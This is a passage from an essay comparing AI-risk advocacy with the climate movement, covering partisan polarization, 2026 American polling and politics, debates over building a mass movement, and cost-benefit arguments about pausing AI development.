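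Nobody seems to have tested whether people still support a pause after being given a balanced account of alignment research. Berg's survey is mildly reassuring. If working on a technical fix made people complacent, alignment researchers should be among the most complacent, yet they broadly favoured a pause or a dramatic slowdown. As with geoengineering, the greater worry is that executives and politicians will use the prospect of a fix as an excuse.

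The Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed its position after disappointing results from its own research. It worked on alignment theory for most of its history, but in January 2024 it announced that such research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and gave priority to persuading governments to halt AI development. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, have since begun addressing the general public, after decades of treating mass persuasion as a distraction.

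#### Preparing society

Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, argue that controlling which AI systems get built becomes harder as more developers can build them, and that such controls block useful applications along with harmful ones. They therefore want governments to put effort into adaptation, which means reducing the damage that advanced AI does once it has spread. This would include protecting water systems from cyberattacks and checking orders for synthetic DNA.

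*Notes from the other existential risk* quotes this argument and suggests that AI safety advocates may resist adaptation as climate campaigners once did. But it names no advocate who has rejected such measures. PauseAI describes its supporters as an organised constituency that would help any serious safety policy, and the pause as the single clear demand that a movement needs. Some campaigners may privately regard adaptation as surrender, but the parallel with climate campaigners is so far unproven.

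Adaptation works better against some harms than others. The institute's panel most often expected major AI disasters to come from cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, and better defences could limit both. Because nobody can adapt to extinction, an advocate who worries only about that could reasonably put prevention first, but would still need a reason to oppose spending on the lesser dangers.

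### Other mistakes that AI advocates might repeat

*Notes from the other existential risk* draws four more parallels, one of which concerns thresholds. Campaigners treated 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, although scientists had described many separate thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. Arguments over the date when AI will match humans could create the same problem. "AI 2027" has already had it, since it never claimed certainty about the year in its title.

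Another parallel concerns China, which many climate campaigners saw as undermining climate action. China is still the largest emitter, but it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. The author thinks that people who dismiss China as a partner on AI may be making the same mistake. AI risk advocates could be closed to evidence on this question, but the belief that China won't cooperate most benefits American companies that want to avoid regulation. Campaigners for a global treaty have to assume that China might sign.

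The remaining two are about persuasion. Climate campaigners relied too much on facts and fear, and they expected disasters to produce action on their own. Neither habit shows that someone is closed to evidence about remedies, but a campaigner who ignored repeated failures to persuade would be making a similar mistake.

### Whether AI researchers become the enemy

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, has described two futures for the AI safety community. In one, it knows so much about the latest models that the best young researchers want to join it. In the other, it becomes like environmentalism, reaching more people but growing so hostile to those who build AI that it drives away the people who understand the technology best.

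A former organiser of Fridays for Future protests replied that this was unfair to climate activists, who had supported scientists and insisted that everyone listen to them. The organiser was embarrassed by how many activists opposed nuclear power, but thought the movement had done more good than harm. The organiser also thought that being against AI was different from being for AI safety. Ngo answered that he had been describing a possible future, though some people in AI safety already saw researchers who make AI more capable as opponents. He thought the right comparison was with an oil executive who wants to learn how to cut the company's emissions, whom activists would probably treat coldly.

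The two were partly talking about different people. Climate scientists and oil executives are separate groups, so climate activists can trust the scientists and fight the executives. In AI, the people who best understand the danger often work for the companies that create it, so a campaigner who wants to listen to the science has to listen to some of them.

There are signs of both futures. The company employees who signed the letter on pacing development evidently don't see the movement as an enemy. But hostility is growing too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) noted that online debate had begun to turn tribal, with each side calling the other "doomers" or "accelerationists". The PauseAI appeal predicts that effective altruism, the movement whose donors paid for much early AI safety research, will split into supporters and opponents of the AI industry,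 and its author has given up trying to persuade effective altruists. If campaigners stopped believing anyone who works for an AI company, they would lose some of their best evidence, such as OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in.

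## Political polarization over climate and over AI risk

Identity-protective reasoning is more likely once an opinion marks people as members of a party, because they then have more to lose by changing their minds. Party politics could therefore lead AI risk advocates to hold the commitments that premise 3 predicts, even if few hold them now. Environmentalism in the United States became a mark of party membership in about twenty years.

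### Disagreement, sorting and hostility

Polarization can mean that people disagree more about an issue, that their opinions line up more closely with their party, or that the parties dislike each other more. Take a town of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans in which half of the residents want a limit on emissions. If 25 people from each party want it, the residents disagree but the parties do not. If 45 Democrats and 5 Republicans want it, the town is still split 50–50, but the gap between the parties has grown from 0 to

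45/50 − 5/50 = 80 percentage points.

Political scientists call it sorting when people's views on an issue come to line up with their party. Sorting matters even when nobody has won the argument, because a politician who wants a limit, such as a cap on emissions, can no longer find votes in both parties, and whether the limit survives depends on the next election.

Hostility means disliking the people on the other side, so residents might object to a neighbour from the other party even if the two parties' policies hardly differed. Hornsey's Australian survey measured warmth towards opponents, but such questions are much rarer than questions about policy, so most of the evidence on climate and AI concerns sorting.

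### How American environmentalism became partisan

Jeffrey Heninger traced the growing partisan divide over the environment in *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, a 2024 report for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In the late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to say that the country spent too little on the environment. The gap closed during the 1980s. In 1990, more than 70% of each party wanted the government to spend more, according to AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* Over the next two decades, Democrats' support stayed roughly constant while Republicans' fell dramatically. In Gallup polls, the gap between the parties on whether global warming will seriously threaten respondents' own way of life grew from 15 points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021.

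Heninger doubts that the Republican preference for small government made polarization over the environment inevitable. Ronald Reagan cut regulation but still backed the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Senate ratified it unanimously. The party's position on the environment changed between 1985 and 2005, while its economic principles stayed much the same.

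He explains this by a series of alliances. In the early 1980s Al Gore, then a young Democratic congressman, led hearings against cuts to climate research. Environmental organisations began to work seriously on global warming after the hot, dry summer of 1988, and in 1992 the Sierra Club endorsed Bill Clinton, who had chosen Gore as his running mate. Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose climate policy, and it spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations. Conservative think tanks joined in later than people tend to assume. Only one regularly promoted climate scepticism in 1995, and large numbers of sceptical publications began to appear in 1996 and 1997.

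The failure of President Clinton's energy tax helped the Republicans. In 1993 he proposed taxing energy content, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). The tax applied even to nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit very little carbon, and the administration kept adding exemptions for particular industries. Congress replaced it with a small petrol tax. Members who had backed the original lost support in 1994, when Republicans won the House of Representatives for the first time in forty years.

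The other defeat was the Kyoto Protocol. The Senate had voted unanimously against any treaty that limited emissions from rich countries but not developing ones. Clinton's government signed such a treaty anyway and never submitted it to the Senate for approval. Surveys before and after the administration's publicity campaign for Kyoto found that overall support for action did not change, but strong Democrats moved towards the president's position and strong Republicans moved away from it.

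*Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of the report, concludes that environmentalists gave fossil fuel companies an opportunity by neglecting Republican politicians who were still receptive.

Partisanship seems to have hurt the movement considerably. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but did not ratify four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Presidents have taken the country in and out of the Paris Agreement. AI Impacts also counts far fewer major environmental laws after 1990, though this is weaker evidence because Congress had already passed the main laws on air, water and waste and may have had less left to do. The largest American climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, passed with no Republican votes. Republicans repealed much of it in 2025, which fits Heninger's view that one party's victories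 don't last, though a bill that large might never have passed if it had needed support from both parties.

Heninger mainly advises other movements to make allies in both parties and to keep trying after a partisan gap has opened, because the gap can always widen. He also warns against proposing badly designed bills, because a defeat gives opponents something to rally against. He cautions activists against mission creep, the gradual adoption of goals beyond the original one, because fewer people agree with environmentalists about rivers, abortion and the Middle East together than about rivers alone. He recommends local campaigns, since neighbours often cooperate across party lines on a dam or a polluted river. He also advises activists to keep factual claims separate from policy demands, so that someone who rejects the policy has less reason to reject the facts.

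### Was the movement to blame?

*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* accepts that the parties divided in the 1990s and finds it somewhat plausible that Clinton and Gore were partly responsible. But the reviewer found hardly any evidence about what environmental organisations themselves did in those years, and none that they worked exclusively with Democrats. Heninger rules out other explanations and blames what is left, which is a risky method when so many things were changing at once. He also doesn't say which Republican could have played Gore's role in the movement. The reviewer suggests instead that a clash was unavoidable because environmentalists and fossil fuel companies were both powerful enough to win over a major party. In this account, the clash came in the 1990s because politicians then first proposed policies that would seriously hurt the companies' profits.

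These objections weaken Heninger's advice more than his account of the history. If the companies would have captured one party anyway, environmentalists who tried to win over Republicans would have wasted their time. They might also have lost Gore as an ally, and he came within a few hundred Florida votes of winning the presidency in 2000.

Industry money can't be the whole explanation either. The gap kept growing after the Global Climate Coalition disbanded in 2001, although some companies and think tanks carried on the campaign.

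Voters also take cues from party leaders, sometimes including leaders they dislike. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of American news coverage and found that Democratic politicians appeared in climate stories more often than Republicans and with a more consistent message. Republican scepticism tended to rise after Democrats spoke out. These findings support Heninger's emphasis on Gore, but they don't show that activists could have chosen a different spokesman, since Gore was one of the few politicians who cared about the climate.

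Climate may also have become partisan because the proposed remedies happened to suit one side. In a 2014 experiment by the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, 55% of Republicans accepted a forecast of warming when the proposed solution relied on the free market, compared with 22% when it relied on regulation. Democrats' answers hardly changed. The bias is not limited to Republicans, since supporters of gun control played down the danger of violent burglars when more guns seemed to be the solution. Kahan's geoengineering experiment showed a similar pattern.

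These explanations are largely compatible. Companies paid for sceptical arguments, politicians spread them, and many Republicans were glad to hear that they need not accept new taxes and rules. The role of activists is the least well documented.

### Countries where climate divides people less

The gap between left and right over climate varies widely between countries, which suggests that concern about the climate is not inherently left-wing and that committed activists do not always divide the public. In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked people in 17 rich countries whether they would change how they lived and worked to limit warming. Left and right did not differ significantly in seven of them, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea. The American gap was almost twice as large as the next largest. French and South Korean politics are highly partisan on other subjects, so partisanship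 in general does not explain the difference.

Extinction Rebellion's supporters had been blocking roads in Britain for more than two years by the time of Pew's survey, and people on the left and right there were still about equally willing to change their habits. Strong commitment among activists therefore doesn't have to produce a partisan public. But Pew asked about personal sacrifice, which is different from support for a carbon tax.

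A 2018 study of 25 countries by Matthew Hornsey and two colleagues similarly found that the link between conservative politics and climate scepticism was strongest in the United States and weak in most other places. The link tended to be stronger in countries with high emissions per person, where cutting emissions threatens more jobs and profits. This favours the reviewer's theory of an unavoidable clash. If that theory is right, other countries may have stayed united partly because they had less to lose from cutting emissions.

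Agreement elsewhere may not last. Almost every British MP voted for the Climate Change Act of 2008, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. The Conservatives were losing voters to Reform UK, a party further to the right that opposes the net zero target. Yet roughly half of Reform's prospective voters want action on the climate, so party leaders seem to have turned against climate policy before many of their voters.

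### Whether disruptive protest divides the public

Most people say they dislike protests that block roads. In a 2022 University of Pennsylvania survey, 46% of Americans said disruptive climate protests made them less supportive of climate action, while 13% said the protests made them more supportive. But people are poor at predicting their own reactions, and respondents may have been judging the protesters more than the cause.

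Ben Kenward and Cameron Brick found that environmental attitudes in Britain grew somewhat stronger in April 2019, when Extinction Rebellion occupied Waterloo Bridge, Oxford Circus and other parts of London for eleven days. Greta Thunberg's visit to Parliament and a David Attenborough documentary about climate change on the BBC, both in the same fortnight, could also have caused the change. Still, there was clearly no large backlash, and two months later a Conservative government committed the country to net zero emissions by 2050.

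Later work examined whether radical groups increase support for moderate ones. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil members climbed gantries over London's M25 motorway and stopped traffic for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The rise was small, and without a comparison group the researchers couldn't be sure what caused it. Two of the researchers also worked for Social Change Lab, which studies protest and is broadly sympathetic to it.

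Experiments by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg provide better causal evidence. Participants who read about a group with radical tactics became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Reading about a group with radical demands did not have this effect. Feinberg and Willer had earlier found that extreme protests lower support for the groups that carry them out, so a roadblock may reduce support for the group that stages it while increasing support for its more moderate allies.

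These findings don't show whether protest increases hostility. The two camps can come to like each other less even as average support rises. Opinions can also sort by party while average support stays level, as happened with Kyoto. Most of these studies also come from Britain, where climate was not very partisan to begin with.

### American opinion on AI in late 2026

AI is much less partisan than climate change, but a gap between the parties has appeared. In early June, YouGov (2026) found that similar majorities of Democrats and Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a larger difference in an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults from late September. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters earlier that month, asked whether they put safety or innovation first and what they thought of the president's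 AI policy.

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May–June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Labow, September | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| *Trump and AI*, September | Safety matters most | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| *Trump and AI*, September | Approve of Trump's AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 |

A rise from 5 points to 22 in four months is probably too large to be sampling error alone. But the pollsters used different samples and wording, so it's impossible to tell from these polls how much opinion changed. For comparison, the gap on global warming was 15 points when Gallup began asking about it in 1997, several years after the parties had started to divide.

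The partisan gap on AI depends heavily on the question. Democrats and Republicans in Labow's poll were about equally keen for the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation, but Democrats cared more about the environment, and Republicans cared more about the economy and competition with China. When asked which party they trusted more on AI, 39% said neither, 23% said the Democrats and 21% said the Republicans. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gives Democrats a significant advantage among likely voters, so the result may depend on who is asked and which answers the pollster offers.

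Republican voters have not simply adopted the president's view. In the likely-voter poll, 77% of them approved of Trump's performance overall, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure what they thought of it. Cues from party leaders could have a large effect on those who are unsure.

Americans of both parties accept the danger more readily than Republicans ever accepted climate science after 2000. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% would make companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and only 9% were opposed. If Republicans are about 30% of adults, then even in the unlikely event that every opponent was a Republican, opponents would make up only

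9 ÷ 30 = 30%

of the party. Support for regulation is not peculiar to Americans either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in politically and economically diverse countries wanted strong regulation and preferred safety to innovation.

For now, the parties disagree more about what to give up to reduce AI risk than about whether the risk is real. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, describes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind other countries. Trump voters were especially keen to stay ahead. Campbell and Kay's experiment suggests how this could change. If Republicans come to see a slowdown as a Democratic policy, some may start to doubt the danger as well.

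### Politicians and the administration

In 2024 Donald Trump called AI scary and dangerous. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that as president he has opposed slowing it down, arguing that China would gain an advantage. In September, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable in 2026. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called the alarm about AI a political ploy by the largest companies. He also suggested that someone had orchestrated the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure set off the latest calls for reform (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

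Sacks's suspicion also appears outside the right. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes two Axios journalists who think Anthropic and OpenAI are asking for limits because they don't trust themselves or each other, but adds that the companies may only want to keep out competitors.

Other Republicans disagree with the president. In 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn and the activist Steve Bannon helped defeat a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has argued loudly for state rules. On 11 November 2026, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri went further and backed a national moratorium on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI systems.

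Democrats have been quicker to campaign on AI. They spent $4 million on advertisements about it in four close House races, according to *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026). *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that 21 possible presidential candidates nearly quadrupled their posts about technology on X between January and mid-October. That figure comes from an analysis for Reset Tech, which campaigns for regulation, and it covers posts about phone bans in schools as well as AI.

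Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, as Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reported. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to restrict data centres. In exit polls, 56% of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Mathis (2026), in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*

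These events partly resemble the early 1990s, because one party has a strong reason to adopt the cause and the other party's president has a strong reason to reject it. But Republican politicians are openly divided, and their voters are worried. Data centres are also a local issue, which by Heninger's reasoning should make cooperation across party lines easier. By the end of October, New York was the only state to have passed a moratorium, but legislators had also proposed bans in Republican states.

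### Whether AI safety should become a mass movement

Advocates disagree about whether to build on this public concern. Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, argued in 2025 that a mass movement would do more harm than good. His main reason is that AI policy has to change quickly as the technology changes, and mass movements find it hard to change their demands. A movement formed to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4 would soon have been left with an unworkable policy. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count road deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction go down. Leicht expects a large AI movement to drift from its original aims and be taken over by people with simpler grievances against technology companies.

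Leicht also worries about reputations. Senators listened to public opposition to the ban on state AI laws because they thought it was genuine. If safety groups pay to organise protests, officials may dismiss all such opposition as manufactured. Serious researchers could also get the blame for whatever the protesters do. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only when the public can tell them apart, and he doubts it could when both depend on the same donors. He prefers narrow groups with a clear constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children.

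Events since then have supported some of this. Pull The Plug's march against AI listed many grievances but left out extinction, which is close to the capture that Leicht predicted. But PauseAI dropped GPT-4 from its headline demand without collapsing, although it was small at the time. Public concern is also harder to call manufactured after an election in which most voters said data centres had influenced them.

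The case for capture gets some support from people who favour a mass campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They recommend campaigning on everyday harms to create demand for regulation that would also reduce the larger risks. This could work if the same rules serve both purposes, as independent testing might. But a politician could satisfy parents by banning chatbots for children and do nothing about superintelligence. The finding about existential risk may also be out of date, since PauseAI's recent growth came largely from fear of extinction.

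Supporters of a different kind of movement reply that moderation has already failed. They cite SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits from developers of the largest models. Most of the leading companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. These advocates conclude that even modest laws will fail until the public makes stronger ones seem possible. They want experienced organisers to build coalitions with unions, churches and community groups around the shared worry that AI gives too much power to a few people. The movement would seek democratic control of AI development, binding regulation and a treaty between the United States and China.

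In 2025, California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a milder transparency law, which counts against the claim that moderation is futile. The coalition approach also carries the risk that Heninger describes. The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, which its supporters offer as a model, started with two unions, a student effective altruism group and the Pitt Democrats. The unions have a thousand members each, which gives the coalition a reach that researchers lack, but it will look like a Democratic project unless it also recruits some Republicans.

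#### The cost of a second cause

Others think the greatest danger is AI safety advocates' habit of arguing about unrelated political issues. An astronomer who had found an asteroid heading for Earth would seem less credible if she also campaigned about planning laws. On this view, advocates can't avoid politics, since they want governments to control computing power and sign treaties, but they should stay silent on immigration, housing and the Middle East. Opponents of the climate movement persuaded many Republicans that it was part of a broader political agenda they disliked, even though campaigners thought saving the planet was a cause for everybody.

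Some critics reply that avoiding the left was a mistake. They argue that left-wingers were suspicious of AI companies from the beginning, and that if safety researchers had shared this suspicion, they would not have taken jobs at those companies and helped start a race. They also think the left is right to worry about concentrated power, since AI could make a few people dictators before it threatened everyone. They think courting the right would gain little because they see it as committed to industry and military competition.

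The reply is somewhat persuasive as a criticism of the companies' early supporters, but it is hard to test. Many people on the left have also dismissed AI as a fraud that doesn't work, which is nearly the opposite of believing that it could take over the world. The description of the right leaves out Hawley, Blackburn and DeSantis.

Advocates can work with one party on some goals and both on others. Opposition to data centres already brings Democrats and some Republicans together, and it is local, as Heninger recommends. But a campaign about electricity bills is mission creep for a group concerned with extinction, so his advice to work locally conflicts here with his advice to avoid mission creep. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and can hold hearings without Republican help. However, they would need two-thirds of both houses to override a presidential veto, and a treaty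 needs two-thirds of the Senate. Advocates who want an international pause therefore need support from both parties.

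## Differences between the two cases

Climate change and advanced AI are very different problems, but most of the differences don't affect premise 4, which requires only that the two cases be alike in relevant ways. A difference is relevant if it makes advocates more or less likely to misjudge remedies, or if it changes how anyone could tell that they had misjudged them.

### Evidence and consensus

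Climate scientists have more than a century of thermometer readings and ice cores going back 800,000 years. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the exact question. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* adds that warming is easier to measure than AI's capabilities or dangers, and that success in AI safety may look like just another year without a disaster.

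AI risk advocates have less evidence available to them than climate advocates do, which weakens the charge that they ignore it. But with little data to test their views against, mistaken advocates may also stay wrong for longer. They will have less excuse for such errors as researchers test more systems.

### A few developers and billions of emitters

A country that stops burning coal needs another source of energy, so rejecting nuclear power was costly, but a government can stop a large AI training run without building anything to replace it. *To Address AI Risks* puts the cost of rebuilding the world's energy system at many trillions of dollars and calls the cost of AI safety measures trivial in comparison. It also says that red tape now mostly blocks green projects, whereas obstructing AI tends to help safety, though it also holds back useful applications.

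Climate activists made some of their worst mistakes by opposing a new technology. An AI campaigner with the same reflex would at least be opposing the source of the danger, which considerably weakens the argument from the climate case.

Obstruction can still backfire. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists more than a dozen ways a pause could do harm. Development might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance in a dangerous leap once the pause ended. These harms would parallel the extra coal Germany burned after closing its reactors, but they are only forecasts.

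### Speed and reversibility

The dispute over nuclear power has lasted fifty years, which gave the Finnish Greens and others time to change their minds. AI advocates may have much less time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a gap of only 18 months, if development runs at full speed, between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. An advocate who took ten years to reconsider a remedy would be far too late. The short timeline strengthens the argument because errors would do more damage, but it also leaves less time for commitments to harden.

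One mistake is also easier to reverse than the other. A government can lift a pause, but nobody could undo human extinction. Someone who expects to learn more by waiting therefore has a good reason to wait, even if she has no attachment to any cause. Bostrom replies that a pause could become a permanent ban, and that the deaths of people waiting for better medicine are also irreversible.

### What the technology promises

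Fossil fuels brought huge benefits, but people can get the same electricity from other sources. Solar power eventually undercut coal on price, so activists who had said clean energy didn't require sacrifice turned out to be partly right. *To Address AI Risks* expresses doubt that safe AI will ever undercut unsafe AI in the same way.

AI risk advocates face a harder trade-off than climate advocates and so have more reason to think wishfully, which strengthens the argument. For example, they may be too quick to accept that a pause would have no downside because specialised AI could still develop the new medicines. This might be true, but an advocate who wants it to be true should check how much of the medical progress depends on the systems she wants to stop.

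### Advocates who build or study AI

For decades, few people in the oil industry publicly acknowledged global warming, whereas many of the people who warn about AI work for the companies that build it, or used to. They know the technology well, and their warnings could cost them money. Both facts make them less likely than outside campaigners to misjudge a technical remedy.

However, insiders have biases too. An engineer with shares in an AI company has a financial reason to prefer safety research to a pause. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of motivated reasoning driven more by glory and ambition than by money. If that's right, insiders tend to err in the opposite direction from the one the argument predicts. The protesters outside the offices are more like climate activists, so the argument applies better to them.

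### A sacred value or a very large stake

An advocate who says that no medical breakthrough is worth a risk of human extinction sounds like someone with a sacred value. But she may simply be weighing the benefit against a very large loss. A weigher accepts a risk *p* of losing *L* in return for a benefit *B* whenever

B > p × L.

Someone who treats *L* as finite will accept any risk below B/L, but a holder of a sacred value has no such threshold. Both may reject a risk of 10% and disagree only when the risk is smaller.

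Refusing every trade-off is weaker evidence of a sacred value in an AI advocate than in a climate advocate. *To Address AI Risks* says there is no plausible way for climate change to wipe out humanity. An advocate who believes AI could do so can therefore justify the refusal by the size of the loss more easily than a climate advocate can.

Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), illustrates how much the answer can vary for someone who weighs AI's risks against its benefits. Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and society can stop using it at any time. If each doubling of income is worth as much as the one before, society should continue for 40 years. Incomes would rise 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money matters much less to people who are already well off, society should stop after four and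 a half years, when the total risk would be 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, society should not start using AI under either assumption. Jones admits that the annual risks are "completely made up".

Medicine changes the answer again, because extra years of life are in the same units as the lives at risk. If AI also cut death rates in half, the acceptable risk would jump from 4% to 25% or more, Jones says in SIEPR's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*

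In the 2025 paper, Jones asks how much society should spend to reduce the risk from AI. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person. If the risk is 1% over the next decade and spending could remove at most half of it, the best level is 15.8% of GDP a year. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises that to 29.5%.

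These sums are enormous, but they depend on the assumptions. If the risk were only 0.1%, or the spending a fifth as effective, the best amount would be zero. It was also zero in about a third of the 10 million simulations that Jones ran with different assumptions. Someone who demanded such sums might look like a zealot, but a person with a sacred value would not stop spending just because the risk had fallen to 0.1%.

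### The cost of a one-year delay

Suppose that a government could delay advanced AI by a year. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Assume that AI medicine would have saved 20 million of them, that every life counts equally, and that the delay creates no new dangers. With 8 billion people alive, the delay breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by

20 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.25 percentage points.

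If the delay lowered the risk from 5% to 4.5%, it would save 40 million lives on average, twice as many as would be lost because of it. If it lowered the risk only to 4.9%, it would save 8 million, and someone weighing lives saved against lives lost who cared only about people alive today would oppose it.

Counting years of life instead of lives can change the threshold. If the patients would have gained ten years each, and the average person would lose 40 to extinction, the break-even cut falls to about 0.06 points.

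#### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom assumes a much larger benefit. He supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If the only choice were between launching it now and never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below

1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

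If people can wait while safety research lowers the risk, the best waiting time in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch. When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose the risk falls by a tenth each year. If it starts at 50%, the formula gives a wait of about nine years, leaving a 19% risk at launch. If it starts at 10%, the formula gives no wait.

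The advice not to wait depends on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years. With 8 billion people, that would be 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Most people with 40 years left die towards the end of that time, not at a steady rate. If you put the actual death rate of about 0.78% into the same formula, the best wait for a 10% risk is four and a half years. The death rate would rise only slightly over that period as today's population aged.

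In Bostrom's more elaborate models, which allow for impatience, risk aversion and safety tests, the best strategy is often to develop AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely, since researchers could learn most from studying the finished system. This pause would come much later than the one campaigners want. In an online preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advised against fixating too much on the specific numbers.

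#### How much safety a delay buys

All these calculations require an estimate of how much a delay would reduce the risk. Gan's scenario uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe (an irreversible loss of control over AI) if development continues at full speed. Under the plan Gan considers, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then resumes development and finishes at most a year late. If safety research is just productive enough for the plan to meet its targets, the risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

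Even if only a tenth of such catastrophes killed everyone, that would cut the risk of extinction by 6.7 percentage points, far more than the 0.25 needed to break even. But Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it achieved nothing, the delay would cause 20 million deaths for no benefit. Two people who both weigh costs and benefits can therefore disagree completely about a pause because they disagree about the factual question of how much safety research achieves.

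#### Replies to Bostrom

Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, which were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Häggström also thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a gamble. That condition is about who should decide, and it would allow the gamble if enough people agreed, so it isn't a sacred value about extinction.

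In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or a world they can understand. Another participant thought a few powerful people might use AI to control everyone else forever, which could be worse than extinction. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse a view that counts only existing people, but thinks it is worth exploring as one part of a more plausible ethics. He also argued that governments already give much more weight to their present citizens than to distant generations.

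The critics have a good case that life expectancy is too narrow a measure. By that measure, launching a system that was certain to kill 96% of people would be worthwhile if the other 4% lived for 1,400 years, since the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Someone might refuse that deal out of concern for fairness, without holding a sacred value.

### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from being born. The table shows how this changes the break-even cut for the one-year delay.

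| Who counts | Lives at stake | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 1 in 400 |
| One future generation of the same size as well | 16 billion | 1 in 800 |
| 100 billion future people as well | 108 billion | 1 in 5,400 |
| Everyone who might ever live, on Bostrom's 2013 estimate | at least 10 million billion | 1 in 500 million |

The last row comes from Bostrom's 2013 claim, quoted by Häggström, that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. For that to be true, at least 10¹⁶ lives must be at stake.

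Someone who accepts that number is still weighing costs against benefits, but in practice she will be hard to distinguish from someone who holds a sacred value. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI to within one part in 500 million, so no realistic finding would persuade her that a year's delay wasn't worth 20 million lives. She might also see little point in studying the evidence on how much a delay helps. This strengthens the argument, because a large enough stake could make an advocate as hard to persuade as devotion would.

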